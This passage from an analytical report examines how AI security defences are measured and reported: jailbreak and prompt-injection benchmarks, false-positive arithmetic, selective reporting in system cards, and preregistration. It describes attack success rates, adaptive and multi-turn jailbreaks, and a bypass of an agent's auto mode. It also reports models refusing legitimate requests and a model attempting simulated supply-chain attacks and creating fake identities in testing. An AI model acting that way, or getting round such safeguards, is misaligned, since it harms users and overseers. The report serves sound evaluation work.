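The benchmark organisation MLCommons keeps the system the same and varies the attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, put 264 hazardous requests to eight open-weight models, first as plain requests and then rewritten with jailbreaks. They measure the decline as

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to the jailbreak versions

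The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of jailbreak requests, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. Without the plain-request rate, a reader might attribute the whole 18.65% to the jailbreaks.

The gap was widest for the requests that models normally answer most safely. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, while those involving sexual content fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Where models usually refuse, a jailbreak has more refusals to overcome and so more room to raise the unsafe rate. The baselines of 1.56% and 20.31% are not general rates, because the team chose requests that at least two of 12 models had answered unsafely in screening, and favoured those that most of the models had answered safely.

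Three of the five large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The gap between the two conditions averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models and about zero for the large ones. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse, or fail to understand an encoded request. They also suggest that the judge might fail to decode the answer.

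Their results can't distinguish between these explanations, but another null arm could help, in which the tester puts harmless requests through the same jailbreaks. A model that refuses an encoded request for a soup recipe is reacting to the encoding, so its negative gap comes with a loss of usefulness for legitimate users. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores together with capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

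The judge is a bigger problem. On 859 labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it made errors at those rates throughout the benchmark, the measured unsafe rate could never fall below 37.9%, even for perfectly safe models. The measured rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the labelled answers must have been much harder to judge than the typical answer, and their error rates can't be used to correct the benchmark's results. If the judge made errors equally often with and without jailbreaks, they would shrink the resilience gap but not remove it. But Maple and colleagues note that answers to jailbreaks are harder to assess, so the judge may well make more errors on those answers and distort the gap.

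### Legitimate work as a test

A utility test gives the system tasks that it ought to complete and counts the failures. For a filter, the main measure is the false positive rate:

false positive rate = harmless inputs blocked ÷ all harmless inputs

A filter's false-positive rate depends on which harmless inputs the tester chooses. Almost any filter will pass a request for a cake recipe. Difficult cases, such as a penetration tester asking for help with a port scan, reveal more about what the filter blocks by mistake.

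A benchmark that AWS released in September 2026 uses only difficult cases. It tests whether a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code, rather than whether a defence protects an AI system, but its safe samples work as a no-attack arm. A model that called everything vulnerable would catch every flaw but fail every safe sample. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, describes 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, of which 9,695 count towards the score. Of the scored samples, 6,988 are code challenges in which the vulnerable and safe versions differ by one small change.

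Whether the code in the other 2,707 samples is dangerous depends on where it runs. For example, a program might seem open to an attack that makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, but a network rule blocks those requests. Permission checks for AI agents have a similar problem, since deleting a folder may be a disaster or exactly what the user asked for.

AWS tested 12 models, which produced many false positives. That result doesn't show the false positive rate on ordinary code, because AWS dropped easy samples and made samples harder whenever models classified them correctly. A company choosing a filter needs a second no-attack arm drawn from its own traffic. AWS publishes the samples but withholds the labels, which guards against one way of gaming the score.

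### Rare attacks and false alarms

A small false positive rate can still overwhelm the people who use or run a system. Suppose an assistant gets a million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its filter catches 99% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. The filter catches 99 attacks and blocks 9,999 harmless requests, so only about one alarm in 100 is real.

With π for the share of requests that are attacks, D for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

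πD ÷ [πD + (1 − π)F]

When attacks are this rare, improving detection barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Detecting every attack would catch one more and leave all 9,999 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000. Weapon scanners at school entrances, such as those sold by Evolv, have the same problem because nearly everyone who walks through is unarmed.

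Reviewing the alarms in the example by hand, at two minutes each, would take about 340 hours. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for each real one may also start approving everything. If the filter blocks requests automatically, the burden falls on users instead, probably unevenly. Someone who writes about malware for a living might trigger the filter several times a day while most customers never notice it.

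Many utility tests are too small to detect false positive rates that matter at this scale. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model refused none of 300 harmless election requests. By the rule of three, zero refusals in 300 independent trials is still consistent with a refusal rate of up to 1%, the rate that produced nearly 10,000 false alarms in the example.

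### Two rates from one threshold

Most filters give each input a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. A filter might behave like this on the same million requests:

| Threshold | Attacks caught (of 100) | False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1% | about 10,000 |
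| Middle | 90 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| High | 70 | 0.01% | about 100 |

A vendor could advertise "99% detection" from the first row and "0.01% false positives" from the last. Both figures would be true, but no customer could have both at once. A detection rate and a false positive rate are meaningful together only if they come from the same version of the filter at the same threshold. A vendor can let customers choose by publishing the whole curve of detection rates against false positive rates and marking the threshold the product uses.

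This trade-off makes a detection rate hard to use on its own. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". The example filter also catches 99% of attacks at its low threshold, but it blocks 10,000 harmless requests at that setting.

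The Opus 4.8 system card reports that, in the coding test with safeguards and thinking on, 2.09% of prompt injection attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.43% against Opus 4.7. Anthropic acknowledges the regression but believes that Opus 4.8 has a better balance between robustness and false positives. That may be a sensible choice, since people will switch off a filter that constantly interrupts them. But Anthropic gives no false positive rate in its prompt injection results, so readers can see the loss in security but not the benefit to users. Its prompt injection results for Opus 5 likewise include no false positive rate for auto mode and no figure for legitimate tasks completed, which leaves the no-attack column of the two-by-two table empty.

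### Published costs

Anthropic does report both columns for the model's own refusals. An early example is its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1. That model gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's rules, and refused 0.08% (±0.09 percentage points) of harmless requests. The top of that range is 0.17%, or 1,700 refusals per million harmless requests.

More recent system cards pair 61 malicious coding requests with 61 permitted ones, some of them sensitive, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic runs each request ten times in Claude Code, without the extra safeguards that may apply in the product. In the July results, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests and completed 91.55% of permitted ones, while Opus 5 refused 89.00% and completed 99.82%. Sonnet 5's refusal rate on malicious requests was therefore about 3 points higher,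 but its completion rate on permitted ones was about 8 points lower. Anthropic acknowledged in Sonnet 5's system card that the model refuses legitimate coding requests more often than its predecessor.

By September, after changes to the test, the results were quite different. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 completed 96.9% of permitted requests, while Opus 5's refusals of malicious ones had fallen to 83.6%. The newer Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests and completed 98.4% of permitted ones. A shift of more than 5 points for the same named model is larger than many of the differences between models, so reports should give the test version for utility figures as well as for attack success rates.

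None of these results shows how much a separate classifier reduces utility, because Anthropic ran the coding test without one. Anthropic's newest models would make a good comparison because, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Giving both products the same attacks and the same legitimate work would fill all four cells of the two-by-two table. For the earlier Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes this loss in words, saying that the classifiers still block some harmless uses but produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

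A utility test that counts only refusals can miss some blocks. When certain classifiers stop a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the test records no refusal even if the reply is worse. Switching models can also affect safety. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with the same fallback was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, but judged the combined system safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

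Delay and computing costs vary greatly with the design. Anthropic's probes are small detectors that read the model's internal activity, whereas a classifier that reviews every action has to process text separately. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions in a task, and before each one a second model reads 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of the session. Those million tokens would cost $8 at Fable 5.2's price for input. If each check takes a second, the task takes 50 seconds longer. A smaller model would reduce both the cost and the delay, but it might also miss more attacks, so the figures for cost, delay and attack success rate must come from the same set-up. An average delay can hide occasional long waits, so a useful claim would also give the delay for the slowest 5% of tasks.

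### False alarms per attack prevented

The no-defence arm also affects how many false alarms are worth tolerating. In the example with a million requests, the filter blocked 9,999 harmless requests and caught 99 attacks, or about 101 false alarms per catch. But many of those attacks would have failed anyway. The number of false alarms for each successful attack prevented is

harmless requests × false positive rate ÷ (attacks × success rate without the defence × detection rate)

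If 4% of attacks succeed without the filter, as in the vendor's test, only four of the 100 would have done damage. The filter prevents 3.96 of those on average, assuming it catches them as often as the rest. It therefore raises about 2,500 false alarms for each successful attack it prevents. A bank might accept that many to prevent the theft of its customer records, but a company whose assistant can only suggest recipes would do better without the filter.

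## Selective reporting in papers, system cards and product claims

A company can mislead readers with true results if it runs several tests and publishes only the ones that went well, or if it chooses measures that are likely to give favourable results. Both are forms of selective reporting and can happen without bad intentions. A team that believes in its filter will tend to look for a mistake when a test goes badly and to accept the result when a test goes well.

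### Choosing among true results

Many AI products work on several surfaces, such as a code editor, a browser and a graphical desktop, and a defence may do well on one and badly on another. For Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards, Anthropic published attack success rates of 0% within 200 attempts in coding and 78.6% in a graphical interface. Publishing only the coding figure would have been truthful but would have hidden the model's vulnerability in the graphical interface.

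WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) uses the same pair of figures to argue that prompt injection depends on the surface, not the model. That goes too far, because attack success also varies between models on the same surface. In the computer-use test that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, attacks succeeded 2.25% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.18% against Claude Opus 5. WorkOS sells login and permission software, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that the surface matters more than the model.

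An average attack success rate can hide a much higher rate on one surface. On the September version of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts. By surface, the rates were 4.1% for graphical interfaces, 0.3% for coding and 0% for other tool use. Without the graphical scenarios, the overall rate would have been 0.3% or lower. Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8, another model on the same chart, on graphical interfaces, which is a reason for caution about that model's result.

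The choice of metric matters as much, because a vendor could describe the same data as a large fall in attack success or as almost no change. In September, Anthropic also reported on a new, stronger automated attacker for coding tasks. Anthropic's prompt injection probes cut that attacker's success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, a fall of more than three quarters. Over 200 attempts, though, the attacker broke 36 of the 40 scenarios with the probes on, compared with 38 with them off.

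A report can also be selective about the kind of attack it covers. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's August update on GPT-5.6 Sol gave a success rate of 0.05% for direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's instructions, and 3.77% for instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages. The second rate is about 75 times the first, and a vendor could advertise either as its "prompt injection" rate. The reported rate also depends on conversation length. VentureBeat reports that the testing company Promptfoo raised its jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by spreading the attack over several turns.

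The choice of attacker can reverse a security ranking. Without probes, Anthropic's older coding attacker succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, so Opus 5 looked more secure. The stronger attacker succeeded 56.87% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5. Anthropic published both sets of results. If it had published only one, readers could not have seen the reversal.

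A developer can also report only part of a test, chosen after seeing the results. The stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 all came through its fallback model, Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. However, a classifier for possible cyberattacks decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it probably removed the ones that looked most dangerous. The implied success rate of below about 0.1% therefore applies only to the remaining requests, and is little evidence of how Fable 5.1 would have handled the others.

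### The best of ten tests

Even if no test is easier than another, publishing the best of several makes a defence look stronger than it is. Suppose a defence lets 5% of attacks through, and its developer tries it on ten tests of 100 cases each. The chance that a given test records no more than two successful attacks is the sum of the chances of zero, one and two:

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 11.8%

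The chance that at least one of the ten tests comes out at 2% or lower is then

1 − (1 − 0.118)¹⁰ ≈ 72%

Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against a defence, and its developer runs several tests of 100 attacks each but reports only the lowest success rate. The chance of reporting 2% or less is 12% with one test, 47% with five, 72% with ten and 92% with twenty. A developer can do this without meaning to hide any results, for example by writing ten versions of a defensive prompt, testing each once and reporting the result for the best one. If the versions are really equally good, this has the same effect as testing one version ten times and reporting the best result. A fresh test of the chosen version would usually give a figure of around 5%.

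If the developer published all ten tests, readers would see about 50 successful attacks in 1,000 cases, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3.8% to 6.5%.

Readers who know only how many tests there were can still make a rough correction. With m tests of n cases each, the chance that at least one records no successes is at most m(1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. Setting that to 5% gives

upper bound ≈ ln(20m)/n

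When a single test records zero successes, the rule of three gives the upper bound as ln(20), or 3.0, divided by the number of runs. For the best of ten tests, the 3.0 becomes 5.3. If the zero in 720 runs for Claude Code's auto mode had been the best of ten such tests, the upper bound would rise from 0.42% to 0.74%, still assuming independent runs. There is no sign that Anthropic picked this result from ten tests, but it has not said how many it commissioned.

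Bigger tests reduce this problem. With 1,000 cases in each test, a defence with a true failure rate of 5% has practically no chance of a result of 2% or lower. Bigger tests don't help when some tests are easier than others. If a defence fails 1% of the time on one benchmark and 9% on another, adding cases makes the 1% figure more precise but doesn't prevent it from being the only one reported.

### What reviews of papers have found

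Several reviews have counted weaknesses in published research, mostly in neighbouring fields. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper. Sampling bias, where the test data don't represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers, and data snooping, where information from the test leaks into the design of the system, in 73%. More than half had some problem with the threat model. These papers used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware and predate today's AI agents, so the percentages don't describe current research on AI defences, though the same kinds of mistakes still occur.

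*Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% of the studies used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without these, readers can't tell a real improvement from a lucky run, so researchers can more easily report only the lucky run without anyone noticing.

Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, provides a clear example of selective reporting. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Singh's team also submitted two identical copies of one model and received different scores, so a company could gain just by entering the same model twice and publishing the higher score. The leaderboard's operators disputed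 parts of the study. A vendor that tests its own filter privately can also publish only its best result, and no leaderboard operator has a record of its attempts.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews research on adversarial robustness, mainly in image classifiers. Its analysis covers only nine sources, which one person selected, so it can't show how common any fault is. Its most useful example is Croce and Hein's 2020 retest of more than 50 defended models with a standard set of attacks. Robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still labels correctly under attack, was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. If the original errors had been random, some defences should have done better than reported. Errors that nearly all favour the defence suggest that the developers used weak attacks or stopped testing once they had a good result,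 but the retest can't distinguish between these explanations.

Talluri also describes a comparison of 16 models under nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Average robustness improved, but in the worst case the models did worse than random guessing. A paper could report only the average and present it as progress. The same analysis describes a problem with testing defences that use randomness, such as adding noise to an image and then removing it. Some researchers tested each image only once, which made these defences look stronger than they were.

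Google's report on defending Gemini against prompt injection includes results that a less open developer might have left out. Samadi (2026), in *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*, notes that the report compared adaptive and non-adaptive attacks across 24 combinations of attack and defence. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16. In the other eight, the non-adaptive attack was more successful, so publishing only the adaptive results would have made the defence look better there.

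Reviews of published papers miss defences that failed and were never written up. Suppose 40 teams each test a different defensive prompt against no defence, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and none of the prompts has any effect. On average, one team will find a significant improvement by chance, because half of the 5% false positive rate is in the favourable direction. If that team publishes and the other 39 move on, the literature will contain one paper reporting that a prompt works and no record of the failures. Other researchers may then waste months on the same ideas.

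Researchers who attack products have the opposite incentive, because they have little to publish if they fail. The average success rate of published attacks is therefore weak evidence of how secure products are in general.

### What system cards disclose

For models released around the start of 2026, VentureBeat compared what three developers had published about prompt injection and related risks:

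| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Google, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate over repeated attempts | Published, for 1 to 200 attempts | Not published | Not published |
| Results with safeguards on and off | Published | Not published | Not published |
| How well the agent evades monitoring | Published | Not published | Not published |
| Outside testers | Gray Swan, UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | More than 400 people | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode |

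This comparison is itself selective, because its rows closely match what Anthropic chose to publish. The first two rows are still basic requirements for judging a defence, and only one of the three developers met them. All three used outside testers, so a long list of testers does not guarantee detailed results.

OpenAI has since published more, including August figures for three GPT-5.6 models. Hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such weaknesses. According to TechRepublic, the rates are averages over test environments, not the probability of a breach in use. Gray Swan's July benchmark, a different test, put Sol at 3.1% for a single attempt, which is reassuringly close.

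Anthropic's September card gives enough detail to check each of its injection tests against the main items of disclosure:

| Test | Counts | Confidence intervals | Attacker adapted to the defence | Null arm | Utility cost of injection safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | No | No: chosen because they worked on several models | No: injection safeguards always off | No |
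| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | No | Partly: trained on the same scenarios, but against earlier Claude models | Yes: probes off and on | No |
| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | No | Partly: optimised on the test scenarios | Yes: probes off and on | No |
| Browser | 110 scenarios, ten attempts each | No | No: developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes: no safeguards and auto mode | No |

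The counts and null arms are good by industry standards. The missing confidence intervals are harder to excuse, because the same card prints 95% intervals on its graphs of how often models think about being graded. Readers can calculate rough intervals for the injection tests from the counts, but they need results for each scenario to account for correlation between attempts at the same one. Leaving out how much the defences reduce utility is more serious, because readers can't work that out from the tables.

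In the coding test, which Anthropic describes as adaptive, Gray Swan trained the attacker on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the new ones. The attacker therefore could not learn to get round the latest model or its probes. The 12.80% success rate with probes on may understate how often an attacker would succeed after practising on the finished product, although few real attackers would get to train on the exact scenarios.

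The text around a table can also be selective. Anthropic writes that the probes reduce success rates "substantially across models" against the stronger attacker. This is accurate for Fable 5.1 and for Opus 5, where the rate fell from 90.93% to 18.21%. But for Sonnet 5 it fell only from 19.47% to 15.76% with thinking on, and from 40.30% to 37.51% with thinking off. The card also calls Fable 5.1 its "most robust Fable-class model to date", after comparing it with Fable 5. Sonnet 5 did better than both Fable models in the card's browser test without safeguards. Samadi suggests asking what claim a table supports and where that claim would overreach, which is a useful check on both of Anthropic's statements.

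### When the test changes between releases

If a company changes its test with every release, readers may be unable to follow its progress. Anthropic's July and September system cards both report results for several of the same models, which shows how much the results for one model can differ between cards. The figures below were measured without safeguards specific to prompt injection. The July figure for Fable 5 comes from a chart reproduced by The Decoder.

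| Model and test | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5, coding, per attempt | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, per attempt | 0.31% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5, computer use, labelled "without thinking" | 0.39% | 3.57% |
| Opus 5, browser, per attempt | 3.70% | 2.09% |
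| Sonnet 5, browser, per attempt | 0.93% | 0.28% |

Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, and Anthropic had begun requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. In the new test, both Claude models were more than twice as vulnerable as in July. In this case, comparing results across the two tests understates the newest model's improvement. The July figure for Opus 5 was about twice the September figure of 1.0% for Fable 5.1, but on the same test Fable 5.1's rate was nearly four fifths lower than Opus 5's.

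Anthropic also removed some older models from the benchmark because contestants in recent red-teaming competitions had designed attacks specifically for them. This is a fair reason, since those models would look worse than models that faced only attacks tailored to others. But it leaves every model on the chart facing attacks designed for other models, so the rates are better for comparing models than for estimating what a determined attacker could do to any of them.

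The coding result for Opus 5 got worse because the test now included the cyber classifier. In September that classifier sent 57% of the requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. Sonnet 5 had no such fallback, and its rate hardly changed. A safeguard against one kind of misuse made the system more vulnerable to another, and a developer that kept testing the model without its classifiers would not have had to report this. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

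Some of the July figures were wrong. Gray Swan found that a changed default setting had left thinking on in runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models. With thinking actually off, attacks on Opus 5 in the computer-use test succeeded about nine times as often. Readers of the July card would have concluded that thinking made little difference on that test, when turning it off appears to leave the model much more vulnerable. Anthropic explains the error in the new card, but people who relied on the old one may never see the correction.

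The browser test is harder to interpret because it shrank from 129 scenarios to 110, and the section on it gives no reason. Both models that appear in the two cards did better on the smaller set. For Sonnet 5, successful attempts fell from about 12 in 1,290 to three in 1,100, a larger drop than chance would usually produce if attempts were independent. Anthropic may have removed faulty scenarios, removed some of the hardest ones, or changed another setting. If the remaining 110 scenarios are the same, publishing the July results for the 19 missing ones would show how much of the improvement came from removing them.

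The range of attempts has changed as well. In April, Gray Swan tested Claude Mythos Preview on 19 scenarios and reported success rates for up to 100 attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on that model's system card. The July and September benchmarks stopped at 15 attempts. The extra attempts can matter. The Decoder reports that the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled between ten attempts and 100. Anthropic still publishes results for persistent attackers in other tests, which cover 200 attempts, but results from the two versions of the external test can't be compared beyond 15 attempts.

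A developer can avoid most of this confusion by running one old model on both the old and new versions of a test, which would show how much of the change in results came from changing the test. Keeping a small part of the test the same from release to release would take less work, though developers might gradually tune their models to that part.

### From system card to product claim

The announcement that most people read tends to leave out details in the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", which leaves out the possibility that some results were about the same. The card's summary also says that, of the models compared in agentic security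 tests, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests and helped with the largest share of legitimate ones. The announcement's paragraph on safety improvements mentions only that the company's alignment testing "still has limits".

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra followed a similar pattern. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a new test, compared with 0% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the announcement omitted less flattering findings by independent testers that were in the system card. In those tests, Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. This example concerns how the model behaves rather than how well it resists attackers, but the reporting was selective in the same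 way. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a note that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", according to the card's change log.

Claims without numbers are even harder to interpret. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than Sol, based on offline tests and internal and external jailbreak testing. The phrase does not quantify the improvement, so it could describe a fall in the jailbreak success rate from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 0.1%. It also does not indicate how many harmless requests the new protections block.

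A percentage can be just as narrow, which readers may miss if they overlook what it is a percentage of. The 99% figure for Claude Fable 5's new classifier covers a single jailbreak technique. As Poireault reports, that technique had prompted US export controls, so Anthropic knew about it when it built the classifier. The figure is relevant to anyone worried about a repeat of that incident, but it doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques, which the next attackers who matter will be using.

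Some vendors of separate filters have done better than this. Meta's 2025 model card for Prompt Guard 2, a free filter for detecting attacks, reports that the larger version catches 97.5% of English jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%. It also gives the processing time and how far the filter reduces attacks on agents at a 3% loss of utility. Pairing the figures in this way prevents a vendor from quoting detection at one threshold and false positives at another. But even full disclosure of static test results doesn't show how a filter performs against attackers who adapt to it. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded 94% of the time against PromptGuard in an agent benchmark.

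Auto mode is the best-documented case of a product's headline result failing to hold up in a later test. Within three weeks of the 0.00% result, wunderwuzzi published a working attack.

### Innocent explanations

Some results are missing because testing is expensive and the number of combinations grows quickly, not because a developer hid them. Four surfaces, two thinking settings, three levels of safeguards and five models make 120 configurations, and 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios in every configuration would require 960,000 runs. Any developer has to leave out most of these runs. A fair assessment depends on whether the developer chose what to leave out before or after seeing results.

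Developers withhold details of working attacks for security reasons, and a small research group may be unable to get permission to publish logs from a commercial product. Security concerns can also determine which configuration is tested, as when Anthropic began requiring outside testers to keep its classifiers on. A developer can still say how many tests it ran, or that it withheld one and why.

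Threats also change, so a good test has to change with them. Keeping last year's attacks to make results comparable over time would reward developers for stopping attacks that nobody uses any more. Nearly all of Anthropic's own models looked much worse against its stronger coding attacker, which is the opposite of what a company would want if it were changing the test to make itself look good.

Gray Swan and Anthropic fixed grading errors in the April benchmark before publishing the results for Mythos Preview, according to the *Gray Swan* page of the notes on that model. Developers should fix such errors, but the choice of which results to check can introduce bias. Suppose a judge wrongly counts ten failed attacks as successes and misses ten real successes. The errors cancel out, so the success rate is correct. If the developer then reviews only the attacks marked as successes, it will remove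 the first ten errors but not the other ten, and the published rate will be too low. A developer should check a random sample of the attacks marked as successes and of those marked as failures, or have someone check the results without knowing which product they came from.

### Preregistration

In medicine, the usual remedy is preregistration. Researchers put their planned tests and main measure in a dated public record before they see results, so that readers can compare the plan with the paper. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found some evidence that this matters when they reviewed large heart and lung trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became common, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main measure. Of the 25 published later, only two did. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain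 the whole drop from 57% to 8%, but a drop that large suggests that some earlier researchers chose their main measures after seeing results.

A useful registration for an AI defence would list the product version and settings, the scenarios, the attacker's budget and stopping rule, the definition of success and the judge. It would also specify one headline measure, such as the share of scenarios broken within 100 attempts, and how to handle runs that crash. The developer could still report other results, as long as it labelled them as additions.

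A developer can register scenarios without revealing them by publishing a cryptographic hash of the scenario file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Nobody can reconstruct the scenarios from the hash, but changing a single character in the file would produce a different hash. When the developer later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that the developer has removed no scenarios since registration.

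Adaptive attacks are harder to register in advance, because the tester can't predict what an attacker will invent. Registering the test conditions instead of the attacks mostly solves this problem. If the plan allows three specialists 40 hours each and the developer publishes after 15 hours, readers will notice. The plan should also let testers follow up unexpected findings, since forbidding this would make the test worse.

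Preregistration does not prevent a developer from choosing a poor test. The developer could register 100 easy attacks, stop all of them and truthfully report that it followed the plan. It could also run the test privately and register it only after learning the outcome. Such private runs are harder if an outside tester holds the scenarios and records every run, including those the developer pays for but decides not to publish. Readers would then know how many tests were run and could correct for the developer reporting only the best result.

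Someone also needs to check published results against the plans. For the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that only nine reported exactly the planned outcomes. This happened even though medicine has journals, regulators and decades of practice with registration. When a laboratory publishes its own system card on the day of a product launch, no editor can send it back for revision.

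The decision rule is worth registering along with the test. Discussing Anthropic's November system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that scores on biological risk keep rising without crossing the company's threshold, and asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The same question applies to prompt injection. Unless a developer says in advance that it will delay a release if attacks break more than, say, 20% of browser scenarios, it can decide afterwards that a rate of 25% is acceptable.

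Full registration for every release may be unrealistic when new models arrive within weeks of each other, but a developer can still commit to individual choices in advance. Anthropic wrote in September that the stronger attacker would be its primary coding benchmark "going forward". It made that commitment before the next model's results existed, and readers of later system cards can check whether it kept to it.

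## Evaluation cards and other disclosure templates

A disclosure template is a standard list of facts to publish with a test result. If every report follows the same list, readers can easily find the confidence interval and notice when it is missing. Researchers and governments have written many templates since 2019, mostly for describing models or reporting tests of what models can do. A claim about a defence needs much of the same information, plus some that these templates leave out.

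### From model cards to evaluation cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues published *Model Cards for Model Reporting* in 2019. A model card is a short document that accompanies a machine learning model and explains what it is for, how well it performs and how to use it responsibly. Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk comes from the whole product, not just the model. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards, and Microsoft publishes similar documents called Transparency Notes. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Blueprints of Trust* that these documents have no common structure, which makes products hard to compare.

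Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat proposed a card that also includes a running record of security and safety problems. Each safety flaw would get an identifier, as software vulnerabilities already do, so that users could check whether the developer had fixed it. The record would help link an old security claim to later attacks on the same product, but it would omit anything the vendor doesn't consider a flaw. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed when his attack got through, so his finding might never have received an identifier.

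Other templates describe the evaluation instead of the model. Staufer and colleagues proposed Audit Cards in 2025 to record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as the computing resources, the evaluators' access to data and any independent review (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025, *STREAM (ChemBio)*). Bordes and colleagues proposed Eval Factsheets, a structured format for documenting an evaluation, later that year. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 documentation and testing tools. It credits both templates with covering part of what should accompany a result, but neither with a format for logs of individual runs.

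### Government guidance

NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. In these tests, software runs a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, divides the practices into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NIST's list of updates on its AI work still showed no final version in early December.

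NIST released a draft on uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February 2027. (SI stands for "super intelligence", a term that NIST now uses in several documents.) An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, so it always has a null arm, as a test of a defence should. In another November draft, NIST (2026) updated its taxonomy of attacks to focus on AI agents. Companies that adopted its vocabulary could describe the same attack in the same words.

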